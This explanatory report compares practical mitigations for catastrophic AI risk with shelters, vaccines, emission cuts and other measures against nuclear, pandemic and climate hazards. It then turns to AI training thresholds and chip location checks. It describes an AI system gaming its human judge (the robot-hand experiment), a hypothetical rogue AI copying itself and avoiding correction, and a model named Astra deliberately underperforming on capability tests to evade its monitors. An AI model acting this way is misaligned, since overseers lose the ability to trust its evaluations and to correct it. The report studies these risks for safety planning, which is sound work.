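# Technical and logistical options for mitigating catastrophic AI risk, compared with nuclear, pandemic and climate hazards

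## What is a technical or logistical option, and why was AI said to have none?

Governments prepare for large disasters by making rules, but also by stockpiling vaccines, building fallout shelters and rehearsing evacuation routes. A technical or logistical option is a practical measure of this kind, which acts directly on a hazard or its effects through engineering, operations, supplies or emergency action. A law can require such a measure and a research programme can discover one, but neither is itself a technical or logistical option.

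Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or of a breakdown of essential systems across much of the world. Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are familiar examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one. In 2024, a study for the US government examined six hazards and concluded that AI was the only one for which no technical or logistical options existed.

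### The 2022 Act and the RAND assessment

The study goes back to the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became US law on 23 December 2022. Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The Act, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. This definition doesn't specify a death toll, so the threshold is looser than millions of deaths. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

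Congress wanted a first report within a year and a new one every ten years. Each had to include expert estimates of likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years, a forecast of whether risk would rise or fall over the next ten years, and an account of the assessment's limitations. Congress also ordered a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, including public readiness alerts, domestic supplies of critical goods, and a plan for long outages across several levels of critical infrastructure. Because these are an emergency agency's concerns, the assessment covers what planners could do after a disaster as well as before it.

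The department and FEMA asked RAND, a research institute that runs an analysis centre for Homeland Security, to assess the risks. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the first report to Congress was due. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) described it as the first such assessment. The sales page for RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* lists six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act's definitions named "emerging technologies" rather than AI, but the department and FEMA asked for AI specifically.

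### Four aims, three kinds of effort

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares six different hazards by sorting the measures against them into four aims. Measures can prevent harm by reducing the likelihood of an event or disrupting the mechanism that leads to harm, or they can limit harm by reducing the severity of the effects or improving response and recovery. The scheme is adapted from the work of M. Granger Morgan, a risk analyst who had asked at what points people can intervene in risks from technology.

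The RAND team's example is a severe solar storm, which can knock out electricity grids. A society could rely less on electricity, harden its equipment, or install controls that power down the grid when a storm warning comes. It could also build small local grids and stockpile high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make. And it could store food and pay for repair crews.

Morgan's four aims sort measures by where they intervene. Willis and colleagues also sort them by kind of effort, as acting, governing or learning. Acting covers technical and logistical measures. Governing covers laws, policies and norms that change how people behave. Learning is research and development, for cases where nobody yet knows enough to act or govern. For house fires, fitting a sprinkler is acting, a building code that requires sprinklers is governing, and burning test furniture in a laboratory is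 learning. Any of the three can serve any of the four aims, which gives twelve combinations for each hazard.

The table below sets everyday examples for a house fire beside the entries for AI.

| Mitigation aim | House fire | What Willis and colleagues listed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the likelihood of an event | Sound wiring | Develop safe, secure and trustworthy systems; pause development until safety protocols exist |
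| Disrupt the mechanism that leads to harm | A sprinkler | Oversee AI to determine its risk in specific contexts; keep human oversight of decisions in high-risk domains; monitor performance after deployment; keep the ability to modify or roll back a system |
| Reduce the severity of effects | A fire door | Nothing; the cell is empty |
| Improve response and recovery | A fire brigade | "Not applicable", given uncertain pathways and outcomes |

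Every measure listed for AI is in the preventive half of the table, so the AI column offers almost nothing to a FEMA planner, who works mostly with measures in the other half. The team then sorted the measures for all six hazards by kind of effort and concluded that technical and logistical options existed for every hazard except the catastrophic and existential risk from AI. The remaining measures for AI involved governing and learning.

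### Three pathways to catastrophe

The reason given for "not applicable" was that the pathways were undefined. A pathway is a causal chain from an AI system, or its use, to catastrophic harm. Whether the reason holds depends on how much anyone can say about such chains, and discussing them requires some vocabulary.

A modern AI model consists largely of model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, and they cannot recall it afterward. A frontier model is one among the most capable of its time. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, for instance to run code or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text.

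The simplest pathway is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the case of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (somebody releases an agent such as a pathogen) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Willis and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment that illustrates an early step in this pathway. Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring of a generative drug-discovery model to reward toxicity, and obtained new candidate molecules for chemical weapons. Urbina thought others could easily repeat this with free software and public data. However, synthesising the molecules would still require chemical skill and equipment.

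Loss of control means that an AI system, called a rogue AI, operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Explanations usually start with a gap between what people want and what training rewards. In a 2017 experiment that Willis and colleagues describe, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball, with a human observer judging success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball. This is harmless in a toy setting, but the worry is that a far more capable system with the same kind of fault could gather resources, copy itself and avoid correction. The RAND team compare such a system to the computer worms described in a 1989 paper, which hid themselves and replicated faster than people could delete them. Planners would want containment, which means stopping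 the system from spreading or acting further, without necessarily removing every copy.

Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The fears in the RAND chapter are mostly about a single supercapable system, but the chapter also describes AI gradually displacing human judgement.

Critical systems could also fail catastrophically without an attacker or an AI escaping human control. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a fault in new high-speed trading software. Willis and colleagues use the case to suggest how AI errors in finance could do damage faster than people can reverse it. They also imagine a decision-support system that wrongly reports an incoming nuclear strike to a leader, who orders retaliation. They argue that whether a disruption to power, water or finance becomes a global catastrophe will depend on the weaknesses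 of those systems and the connections between them. Mitigation therefore depends heavily on resilience, a society's capacity to keep essential functions going during a catastrophe and restore them afterwards.

Others divide the risks differently. Willis and colleagues use only two categories, malicious use and AI influencing critical systems in ways misaligned with human goals. Chin lists six risks, including environmental and geopolitical ones, and finds the groupings in earlier overviews fairly subjective. The pathways also overlap, since an attacker could corrupt the training data of a system that protects a power grid. It still helps to separate loss of control from ordinary failure in critical systems, because a faulty grid controller will not copy itself elsewhere when engineers try to switch it off.

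### How the authors reached the finding

Willis and colleagues give no reason for the exception they make for AI, even though they mention "countless technical mitigations" in their own chapter on AI, among them cybersecurity protocols and new methods of training, testing and verification. They also insist that people keep the ability to roll back a system, which means withdrawing a faulty version and restoring an earlier one. Unlike a pause, which is a matter of policy, rollback is an engineering operation, and it seems to meet the team's own description of acting, a measure that people can implement to prevent or reduce a risk.

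One possible explanation is that the authors doubted the AI measures were ready. They write that technical and logistical approaches suit hazards that are better understood and have solutions readily available. It was still unclear how to monitor deployed AI systems or detect performance problems in them. The usual software patch might not work on an AI model, because correcting one would probably require retraining. The authors cite research suggesting that retraining can hide an error instead of removing it. On this reading, people ought to have rollback, but nobody had shown that it would work in a catastrophe.

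But readiness cannot have been the only test, because the same team counted supervolcanoes among the hazards with technical and logistical options despite finding no credible way to achieve either preventive aim. The options for supervolcanoes are warning and evacuation, which are non-preventive, and AI has no measures of that kind. The most consistent explanation, though the team does not state it, is that they regarded the preventive measures for AI as governance or research and had no non-preventive measures to classify. They remark that putting the principles of trustworthy AI into practice involves "both technology and governance", so a measure could easily be classified as either.

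The claim that AI has no such options therefore depends largely on the two lower cells. The severity cell is empty, with no explanation. For response and recovery, the argument is that AI could lead to catastrophe through many undefined pathways, so reviewing how society might recover is impractical and perhaps infeasible. The difficulty of reviewing measures does not show that none would work.

AI was said to have no technical or logistical options partly because its risks are deeply uncertain, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. The definition used by Willis and colleagues also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Nuclear war is deeply uncertain too. Willis and colleagues report estimates of its chance this century that range from negligible to more than 80 percent, yet they still list bomb shelters and food stocks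 as options. Planners can prepare without a probability if they know what a detonation does to a city. For AI, the effects were unknown as well.

Some of these options may already have been known, though. The chapter mainly argues that AI amplifies existing risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. If a model helps someone to start a pandemic, the sick need the same medical countermeasures as in any other pandemic, and the assessment has a column for those. It also advises governments to favour measures that work against several hazards. It says that societal resilience, government capacity and civil defence should help with many hazards, "possibly all", which is hard to reconcile with "not applicable".

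One possible defence of the finding is that the AI column was meant for measures specific to AI, and that counting pandemic response twice would have told planners nothing new. That is a fair way to draw up a table, but it narrows the finding to the claim that AI has no technical or logistical options of its own. The defence is weakest for misuse and strongest for loss of control, where no neighbouring column covers a system that keeps acting despite attempts to stop it.

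The team found no compelling evidence that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, and called such loss-of-control scenarios thought exercises in philosophical circles. More broadly, they judged the evidence inadequate to suggest that AI would lead to global catastrophe in the period they studied. The empty cells may partly reflect this view, since someone who holds it has less reason to look for emergency measures.

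The literature search also had limits. On 11 September 2023, the team searched for work in English published since January 2013. They targeted peer-reviewed articles but also searched a preprint index and some policy collections. Their Google search covered only US government addresses, which excluded the documents that AI developers publish themselves. The AI query combined names for the technology with words such as "attack", "takeover" and "AI safety", but had no term for shutting down a system, containing it or recovering from it. The pandemic query likewise had no term for vaccines, and the nuclear query had none for shelters. Those measures are decades old, however, so anyone writing about pandemics or nuclear war is likely to mention them. AI papers in 2023 could not be relied on to mention shutdown, containment or recovery in the same way.

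A shortage of papers does not by itself explain well why AI was said to have no technical or logistical options, since the search of the main database returned 88 results for AI and 16 for supervolcanoes. The systematic part of the review ended in September 2023, more than a year before publication, so a technical measure that engineers proposed after that date could enter the table only if one of the authors came across it. The AI chapter does cite two documents from the autumn of 2023, the US executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, but both are acts of government.

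## What measures exist for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

The RAND table by Willis and colleagues lists measures for each of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change under all four aims. These measures include bomb shelters, missile defences, food stocks, vaccines and ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. An entry in the table doesn't prove that a measure works, so comparing AI with these hazards also requires knowing how effective the measures are. Some have never been used in the event they were designed for, and others work well but tend to run out.

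### Nuclear war

Willis and colleagues suggest reducing the likelihood of nuclear war by easing international tensions and cutting the number and power of weapons. These are tasks for diplomats, but engineers have also worked on prevention. One of their oldest contributions is a lock for nuclear weapons.

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code, and some designs disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely out of concern about American weapons stationed in allied countries. Engineers can test a lock on a bench without a live warhead. The lock guards against use by thieves and disobedient officers, but not against a launch ordered by a leader who holds the codes, whether deliberately or because of a false alarm.

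Early warning systems are supposed to distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and some minutes later ground radars track the missile itself, which gives operators a second, independent reading. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. Within that time, radar operators have to assess the warning and pass it up the chain of command, and the head of state has to decide how to respond.

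Early-warning systems have produced false alarms in both the United States and the Soviet Union. In November 1979, a training scenario reached live American warning screens and looked like a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would hardly consist of five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. In both cases, people checked the alarm against other evidence and stood down. That is encouraging, but the incidents also show that early warning creates the risk of a state launching its missiles in response to a false alarm.

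If prevention fails, the best understood protection is a fallout shelter. A nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up soil and debris, makes them radioactive and drops them downwind as dust. The main danger to people indoors is gamma radiation, which passes through walls but weakens on the way. Heavy materials such as concrete, brick or earth weaken it most, and distance from the dust also reduces exposure.

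The protection factor of a shelter is the dose rate outside divided by the dose rate inside. With a factor of 10, the people inside receive a tenth of the dose they would receive in the open. The other thing that helps them is time, because fallout decays quickly. A standard approximation is

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

where t is the number of hours since the explosion and R₁ is the dose rate at one hour. Under this rule the dose rate falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, so that after 49 hours it is about a hundredth of what it was after one. Adding up the dose between two times, t₁ and t₂, gives

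D = 5R₁ × (t₁^(−0.2) − t₂^(−0.2))

The gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a dose of around 4 gray over a short period kills about half of those who get no medical care. If all the fallout in a town has landed one hour after the explosion and the outdoor dose rate is then 3 gray per hour, someone outdoors from the first hour to the 48th would receive 5 × 3 × (1 − 0.461), or about 8.1 gray. The table shows this dose divided by rough protection factors for ordinary buildings.

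| Location | Protection factor | Dose from hour 1 to hour 48 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 1 | 8.1 gray | Death in most cases |
| Ground floor of a timber house | 3 | 2.7 gray | Radiation sickness, some deaths |
| Basement of the same house | 10 | 0.8 gray | Mild symptoms at most |
| Middle of a large concrete building | 100 | 0.08 gray | No immediate illness |

In this example, going down one flight of stairs therefore makes a large difference to the radiation dose, and so does waiting before leaving. Someone who spent the second hour after the explosion walking out of town would receive about 1.9 gray, compared with about 0.03 gray for the same walk two days later.

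Real fallout is patchier than this, and a protection factor does not account for the blast and fire closer to the explosion. Shelters also need water, food, toilets and a way to tell people when to leave. Switzerland and Finland maintain shelter places for most of their populations. The United States stocked public shelters in the 1960s but later stopped maintaining the supplies.

Missile defence would destroy warheads before they arrive. Willis and colleagues group it with counterforce, which means striking an enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them. The American system against intercontinental missiles launches an interceptor that releases a small vehicle to collide with the warhead in space. It has hit its target in a little over half of its intercept tests. The tests were planned, with one or a few targets, and the crews knew roughly what to expect.

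Interceptors are less likely to stop a larger attack. Suppose each one has an even chance of hitting. If the defenders fire four at each warhead, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. The United States has fielded 44 of these interceptors, enough to engage 11 warheads this way. The chance of stopping all 11 is 0.94¹¹, or about one half. Russia has well over a thousand long-range warheads ready for use.

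Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats every shot as independent. A design fault, or a decoy that fooled one interceptor, could make all four fail. In space, light decoys travel along the same path as heavy warheads, so the defenders may have trouble telling them apart. The attacker can also respond to a larger defence by building more missiles. The system might stop a handful of missiles from a small nuclear state, which is what its planners intended. A US presidential order of January 2025 extended the goal to attacks by major powers, but nobody has tested a defence against hundreds of warheads at once.

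Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war could come from hunger after the attacks. Willis and colleagues at RAND write that the war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. Burning cities would produce soot, and if enough of it rose into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, it could dim the sun and shorten growing seasons for years. Researchers still dispute how much soot would get that high. Willis and colleagues consider the indirect effects less predictable than the direct ones, though better studied than those of many other global catastrophes.

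One proposed measure against famine after a nuclear war is to stockpile food. An adult living on grain alone would need roughly 225 kilograms a year, so eight billion people would need about 1.8 billion tonnes. World cereal stocks are around 0.9 billion tonnes, which would last six months if shared perfectly, but nobody expects perfect sharing after a nuclear war. Governments could stretch the supply by slaughtering livestock and giving people the animals' grain. Researchers have also proposed cold-tolerant crops, seaweed farming, and factories that turn wood or natural gas into edible sugar and protein. Several of these processes work at a small scale, but no country has shown that it could expand them quickly enough after a war, with damaged ports and power lines. A food reserve would cover the first months, but how to feed people in the second year is mostly a research question.

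### Pandemics

A health service can respond to a new disease only after detecting it. Doctors usually notice one when several patients have similar unexplained symptoms, but by then it may have been spreading for weeks. Wastewater surveillance can shorten this delay for some diseases, because infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewers, often before they see a doctor and sometimes without ever feeling ill.

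Laboratories analyse sewage in two ways. A targeted test, such as the PCR test used for COVID-19, is cheap and sensitive but detects only genetic sequences chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads a broad sample of all the genetic material present, and software then searches for sequences that resemble a dangerous family of viruses or that suddenly become more common. This could in principle reveal a pathogen nobody has seen before, but most of the material comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so a new virus may have to infect many people before enough of it turns up. Sewage testing doesn't identify who is ill, and towns without sewers need another method.

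The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes limited early detection as a persistent problem in the outbreaks of 2025, including those of Ebola, Marburg virus and H5N1 influenza. H5N1, which had infected American poultry and dairy cattle and caused sporadic human cases, exposed gaps in the surveillance of diseases that pass from animals to people.

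The secretariat exists to track the 100 Days Mission, an international goal to have the following ready within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat: accurate rapid tests approved for immediate use, a first set of drugs with emergency authorisation, and a vaccine with emergency authorisation that manufacturers are ready to produce at scale. Most people could still be unvaccinated on day 100 even if the goal were fully met. In 2020, it took about eleven months from the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence to the first emergency authorisation of a vaccine based on a large trial.

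To save time, the mission's supporters want to do much of the work before anyone knows which virus will cause the next pandemic. Viruses in the same family have similar structures, so researchers who have already made and tested a prototype vaccine against one may be able to adapt it to a new member of the family. The supporters also rely on platform technologies, which are manufacturing methods that stay largely the same from one disease to the next. With an mRNA vaccine, for example, developers change the genetic instructions and keep most of the production process. Regulators then have less new material to review, and factories can switch products without a complete rebuild.

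This capability is only partly built so far. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concedes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines are the most advanced of the three tools, and the secretariat believes the scientific foundation for meeting the target exists. But in its latest scorecard, which tracks 13 pathogens, only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of clinical trials since the previous edition. Drugs are further behind, with few candidates in mid-stage trials and the steepest funding cuts.

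Pandemic research funding has focused on COVID-19 rather than on diseases that could cause the next emergency. In the 2024 financial year, funding for priority pathogens other than COVID-19 fell by 29 percent, excluding the two newly added to the scorecard. COVID-19 funding fell by 18 percent, but at $1.5 billion it was still far larger than funding for any other pathogen. H5N1 received $50 million, which the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat compares to the sums spent on two other coronavirus diseases before COVID-19. Funding for platform technologies rose by 21 percent that year, but in August 2025 a US agency terminated 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. The United States had been the largest funder of all three kinds of platform, so its decisions could affect preparations worldwide.

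The response to mpox, a disease related to smallpox, partly tested the system. The World Health Organization coordinated the delivery of more than 1.8 million vaccine doses to 15 African countries. This was a logistical achievement, but the vaccines already existed, so the campaign did not test how quickly people could design a new one. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says the arrangements for activating the system quickly remain under-tested. Its mandate ends in March 2027, and it has not yet settled who will keep the scorecard after that.

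Even if developers meet the target, a fast outbreak can spread widely in 100 days. If infections double every five days and nothing slows them, they double 20 times in that period, and 100 infections become about 100 million. If they double every ten days, 100 infections become about 100,000, which leaves far more people to protect when the vaccine arrives. Planners therefore also want measures that slow transmission without requiring a new drug or vaccine.

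A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. The filter in an American N95 must stop at least 95 percent of the particles in a standard laboratory test. Air also leaks around the edges, so US workplace rules assume a properly fitted N95 cuts exposure by a factor of ten. This factor is the same kind of ratio as a basement's protection factor. Protection drops sharply if the mask fits poorly or the wearer takes it off to eat, and few people can wear one all day.

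Ventilation protects everybody in a room, with or without masks. If an infectious person breathes out virus at a steady rate and the air mixes well, the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the ventilation rate, so going from two air changes an hour to six cuts it to about a third. Filtering and recirculating the air has a similar effect on particles. Neither method does much for someone standing face to face with an infected person, or against a disease that spreads by touch. Portable filters can arrive within days, but installing new ducts and fans across a school system takes years, so most of that installation has to happen before an outbreak.

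Unlike vaccines, respirators can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen, but supplies can run out. The United States handed out tens of millions of respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not fund replacements for most of them before COVID-19 arrived. Demand then rose in every country at once, so imports could not fill the gap.

### Climate change

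Planners have far more time to respond to climate change than to a missile or a virus, but they have already used up much of it. The main preventive measure is to cut greenhouse gas emissions, mostly with equipment already on the market, such as wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. There is little doubt that this works. A wind farm that displaces a coal plant cuts emissions from its first day, and engineers can measure how much electricity it supplies.

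The pace remains uncertain. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest annual assessment, puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. This is partly because renewable energy has boomed since the 2015 Paris climate agreement, while coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than forecast, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). But emissions are still rising, and carbon dioxide accumulates. Another five years of emissions at the present rate would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

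Governments agreed in Paris to try to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. According to a UN assessment, a breach is now unavoidable. In its most favourable scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls, with roughly an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require countries to cut annual emissions by 45 percent, or about 26 billion tonnes, between 2025 and 2035. Their current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent, or 6 to 9 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief.

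Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 if countries continue with present policies, and would still reach 2.6°C if they kept their pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The newspaper attributes the apparent narrowing of the gap between policies and pledges to the United States leaving the Paris agreement, after which analysts used the country's existing policies in the calculation instead of its pledge.

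Whether 2.8°C of warming would be a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. Willis and colleagues consider a rise of 2°C likely, and catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world. They put the chance of more than 4°C, which could be catastrophic globally, at less than 1 percent. They also stress the uncertainty about the tipping points at which parts of the climate system might change abruptly or irreversibly. Cutting emissions reduces the danger at every level of warming, so a government can start before settling the exact threshold.

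Adaptation reduces the damage from the warming that does occur. It includes sea walls, drought-resistant crops, cooling centres for heatwaves, and insurance that spreads losses. Bangladesh is one of the clearest examples. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. Bangladesh later built concrete shelters along the coast and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings. When Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, struck in 2007, the official death toll was about 3,400. The shelters and warnings probably explain much of the difference, though the storms also differed in their tides and in where they came ashore.

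Adaptation has both financial and physical limits. A shelter protects people but not their fields, and a sea wall that works for half a metre of sea-level rise may not work for two metres. Willis and colleagues find many options for adaptation, but the capacity to deploy them varies widely.

Countries can also remove carbon dioxide from the air. *Current levels of CDR*, a chapter by Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), puts present removal at around 2.2 billion tonnes a year, the vast majority of it from planting and restoring forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air and crushed rock that reacts with it, together remove 1.07 million tonnes a year, or 0.05 percent of the total, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2026).

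Some summaries give a figure about twice as large for the newer methods, 2.04 million tonnes, which includes charcoal made from wood. Charcoal stores carbon for longer than wood does, but the trees had already taken that carbon out of the air, so turning them into charcoal removes no more. Net Zero Climate's *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* gives a growth rate of around 40 percent a year for the newer methods. At that rate, going from 2 million tonnes to a billion tonnes a year would take about 18 years, and few industries grow that fast for so long.

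Much more carbon removal is needed. Returning to 1.5°C would require permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes over the century, the Mail & Guardian reports, and the UN authors are not sure this is feasible. At the present rate, it would take about 145 years. Carbon stored in forests is also insecure because forests can burn. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that annual removal would have to reach 8.75 billion tonnes by 2050, four times the current amount, and that national plans fall more than 5 billion tonnes short.

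Willis and colleagues list carbon removal among "experimental geoengineering options". The label suits the newer methods at the scale the climate would require but fits forestry badly, since people have planted trees for centuries and now remove billions of tonnes a year that way.

The label does suit the other kind of geoengineering in the same cell, reflecting sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it would form a thin haze of reflective droplets. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, it put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so.

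However, an eruption is a single pulse, while a deployment would have to continue for decades. If it stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide was still high, the warming it had masked would return within years. Deployment could also shift rainfall, and it would not stop the oceans from absorbing carbon dioxide and becoming more acidic. Small outdoor experiments can show how nozzles and droplets behave, but researchers could learn how a deployment changes the monsoon only by running one at a large scale for years.

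### Five properties of a usable measure

The measures that hold up best share five properties:

- People know the mechanism of harm well enough to see where to interrupt it.
- There is a signal that tells them when to act.
- They can test the measure without waiting for the catastrophe.
- Somebody owns it, with stocks and trained staff.
- There is enough time between the signal and the harm.

Very few of the measures have all five, as the comparison below shows. The entries are judgements, and the difference between adequate and inadequate is often one of degree.

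| Measure | Mechanism | Signal | Test | Owner, stocks and staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout shelter | Well understood | Explosion, public alert, radiation meter | Yes, with instruments and drills | Good in a few countries | Minutes to hours |
| Missile defence against a large attack | Well understood | Satellites and radar | Only against a few targets | Dozens of interceptors for over a thousand warheads | Under 30 minutes |
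| Vaccine against a new virus | Often understood from related viruses | Often late | Clinical trials, but few tests of the whole system | Unstable funding | 100 days at best |
| Respirators | Well understood for airborne disease | Often late | Yes, in laboratories and on wearers | Stocks run down between emergencies | Days, if stocks exist |
| Emission cuts | Well understood | Decades of measurements | Yes, in everyday use | Many owners, none in overall charge | Decades, many already gone |
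| Reflecting sunlight | Cooling understood, side effects less so | Temperature records | Not at full scale | None | Years to prepare |

Missile defence against a large attack has a well-understood mechanism and an excellent warning signal, and the US military is responsible for it and has trained crews. It still falls short because no one can stage a realistic test with hundreds of warheads and there are far too few interceptors. With more money, the military could buy more interceptors, but crews would still have no more than half an hour to act, and the other side might respond by buying more warheads. An official list that includes "missile defences" without specifying the size of the attack doesn't show whether they could stop three missiles or a thousand.

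Several of the other shortfalls have little to do with engineering. Respirators ran out because nobody restocked them. The 100-day vaccine depends on governments paying for factories and trials between pandemics, when voters have other concerns. Changes in emissions can be hard to measure from one year to the next. The estimate for 2025 is slightly below that for 2024, but it is too uncertain to show whether emissions are rising or falling. Countries can still act on the longer record, so uncertainty about a single year does less harm than noisy radar data does in a missile attack.

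We can know how a hazard harms people without knowing how it began. A basement protects people from the gamma radiation given off by fallout dust, whether the war began with a deliberate attack, a false alarm or a stolen warhead. A respirator works against an airborne virus, whether it is natural or came from a laboratory. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence for assessing the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. They still fill in every cell of the pandemic column, because the last steps, in which people breathe in a pathogen and fall ill, are familiar however the pandemic starts.

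## How can a dangerous AI system be kept from being built, stolen or released?

People know more about the first steps towards an AI catastrophe than about the last, whereas they can prepare for the last steps of a pandemic without knowing how it began. A developer trains a model on thousands of specialised chips, stores the weights on its servers and releases the model. Customers then connect it to their own tools and data. Measures are available at each of these four points, and all of them serve the two preventive aims in the table by Willis and colleagues.

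In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), halted or delayed some of their training over safety concerns, so planners now have a record of how this measure works in practice.

### Training: thresholds that trigger a halt

A frontier model goes through two main stages of training. In pretraining, which takes the most time and money, it learns from an enormous dataset. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. A developer can stop either stage and later resume from a saved copy of the weights.

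Developers write capability thresholds to decide when to stop work. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model might become able to do, and the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place by the time a model can do it. The developer tests each new model against the threshold. If a model reaches it before the safeguards are ready, the work is supposed to stop until they are.

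OpenAI published its thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Its name for the most severe level of cyber capability is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at that level if it can do either of the following:

- find flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, including attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about (zero-day exploits);
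- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had crossed the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). If the rule had required confirmation, the paused work could have continued for another 25 days.

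A threshold of this kind may be applied too late, because a developer can test a model only after at least partly training it, when the weights already exist and could be stolen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, as well as before they sell it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

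Capability tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on such tests without being detected, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. But if a later model hid its abilities unprompted, its developer might never learn that it had reached a threshold.

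### Training: tracking the chips

Thresholds bind only the developers who adopt them. A government can also limit who can train a frontier model by controlling AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states reliably track high-end AI chips by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and adding location features to the chips.

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters have to declare who will receive the chips, and officials can inspect some of the sites. But the paperwork doesn't show where the chips actually end up, and smugglers have used front companies in third countries to evade the rules. The government can also loosen the rules, as it did in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia, the main designer of these chips, could sell its H200 chip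 to approved customers in China.

A built-in location check would let officials find out where a chip is without visiting it. The chip holds a secret key. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round-trip time t, in seconds, sets a limit on the distance d in kilometres:

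d ≤ 200,000 × t / 2

A chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is therefore no more than 200 kilometres from the server. Suppose a buyer in Singapore secretly ships the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Its replies to a server in Singapore will take at least 26 milliseconds. The buyer can delay the replies, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed them up.

The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to respond from another machine. If the owner disconnects a chip from the internet, it can't respond, so officials would know that it was missing but not where it was.

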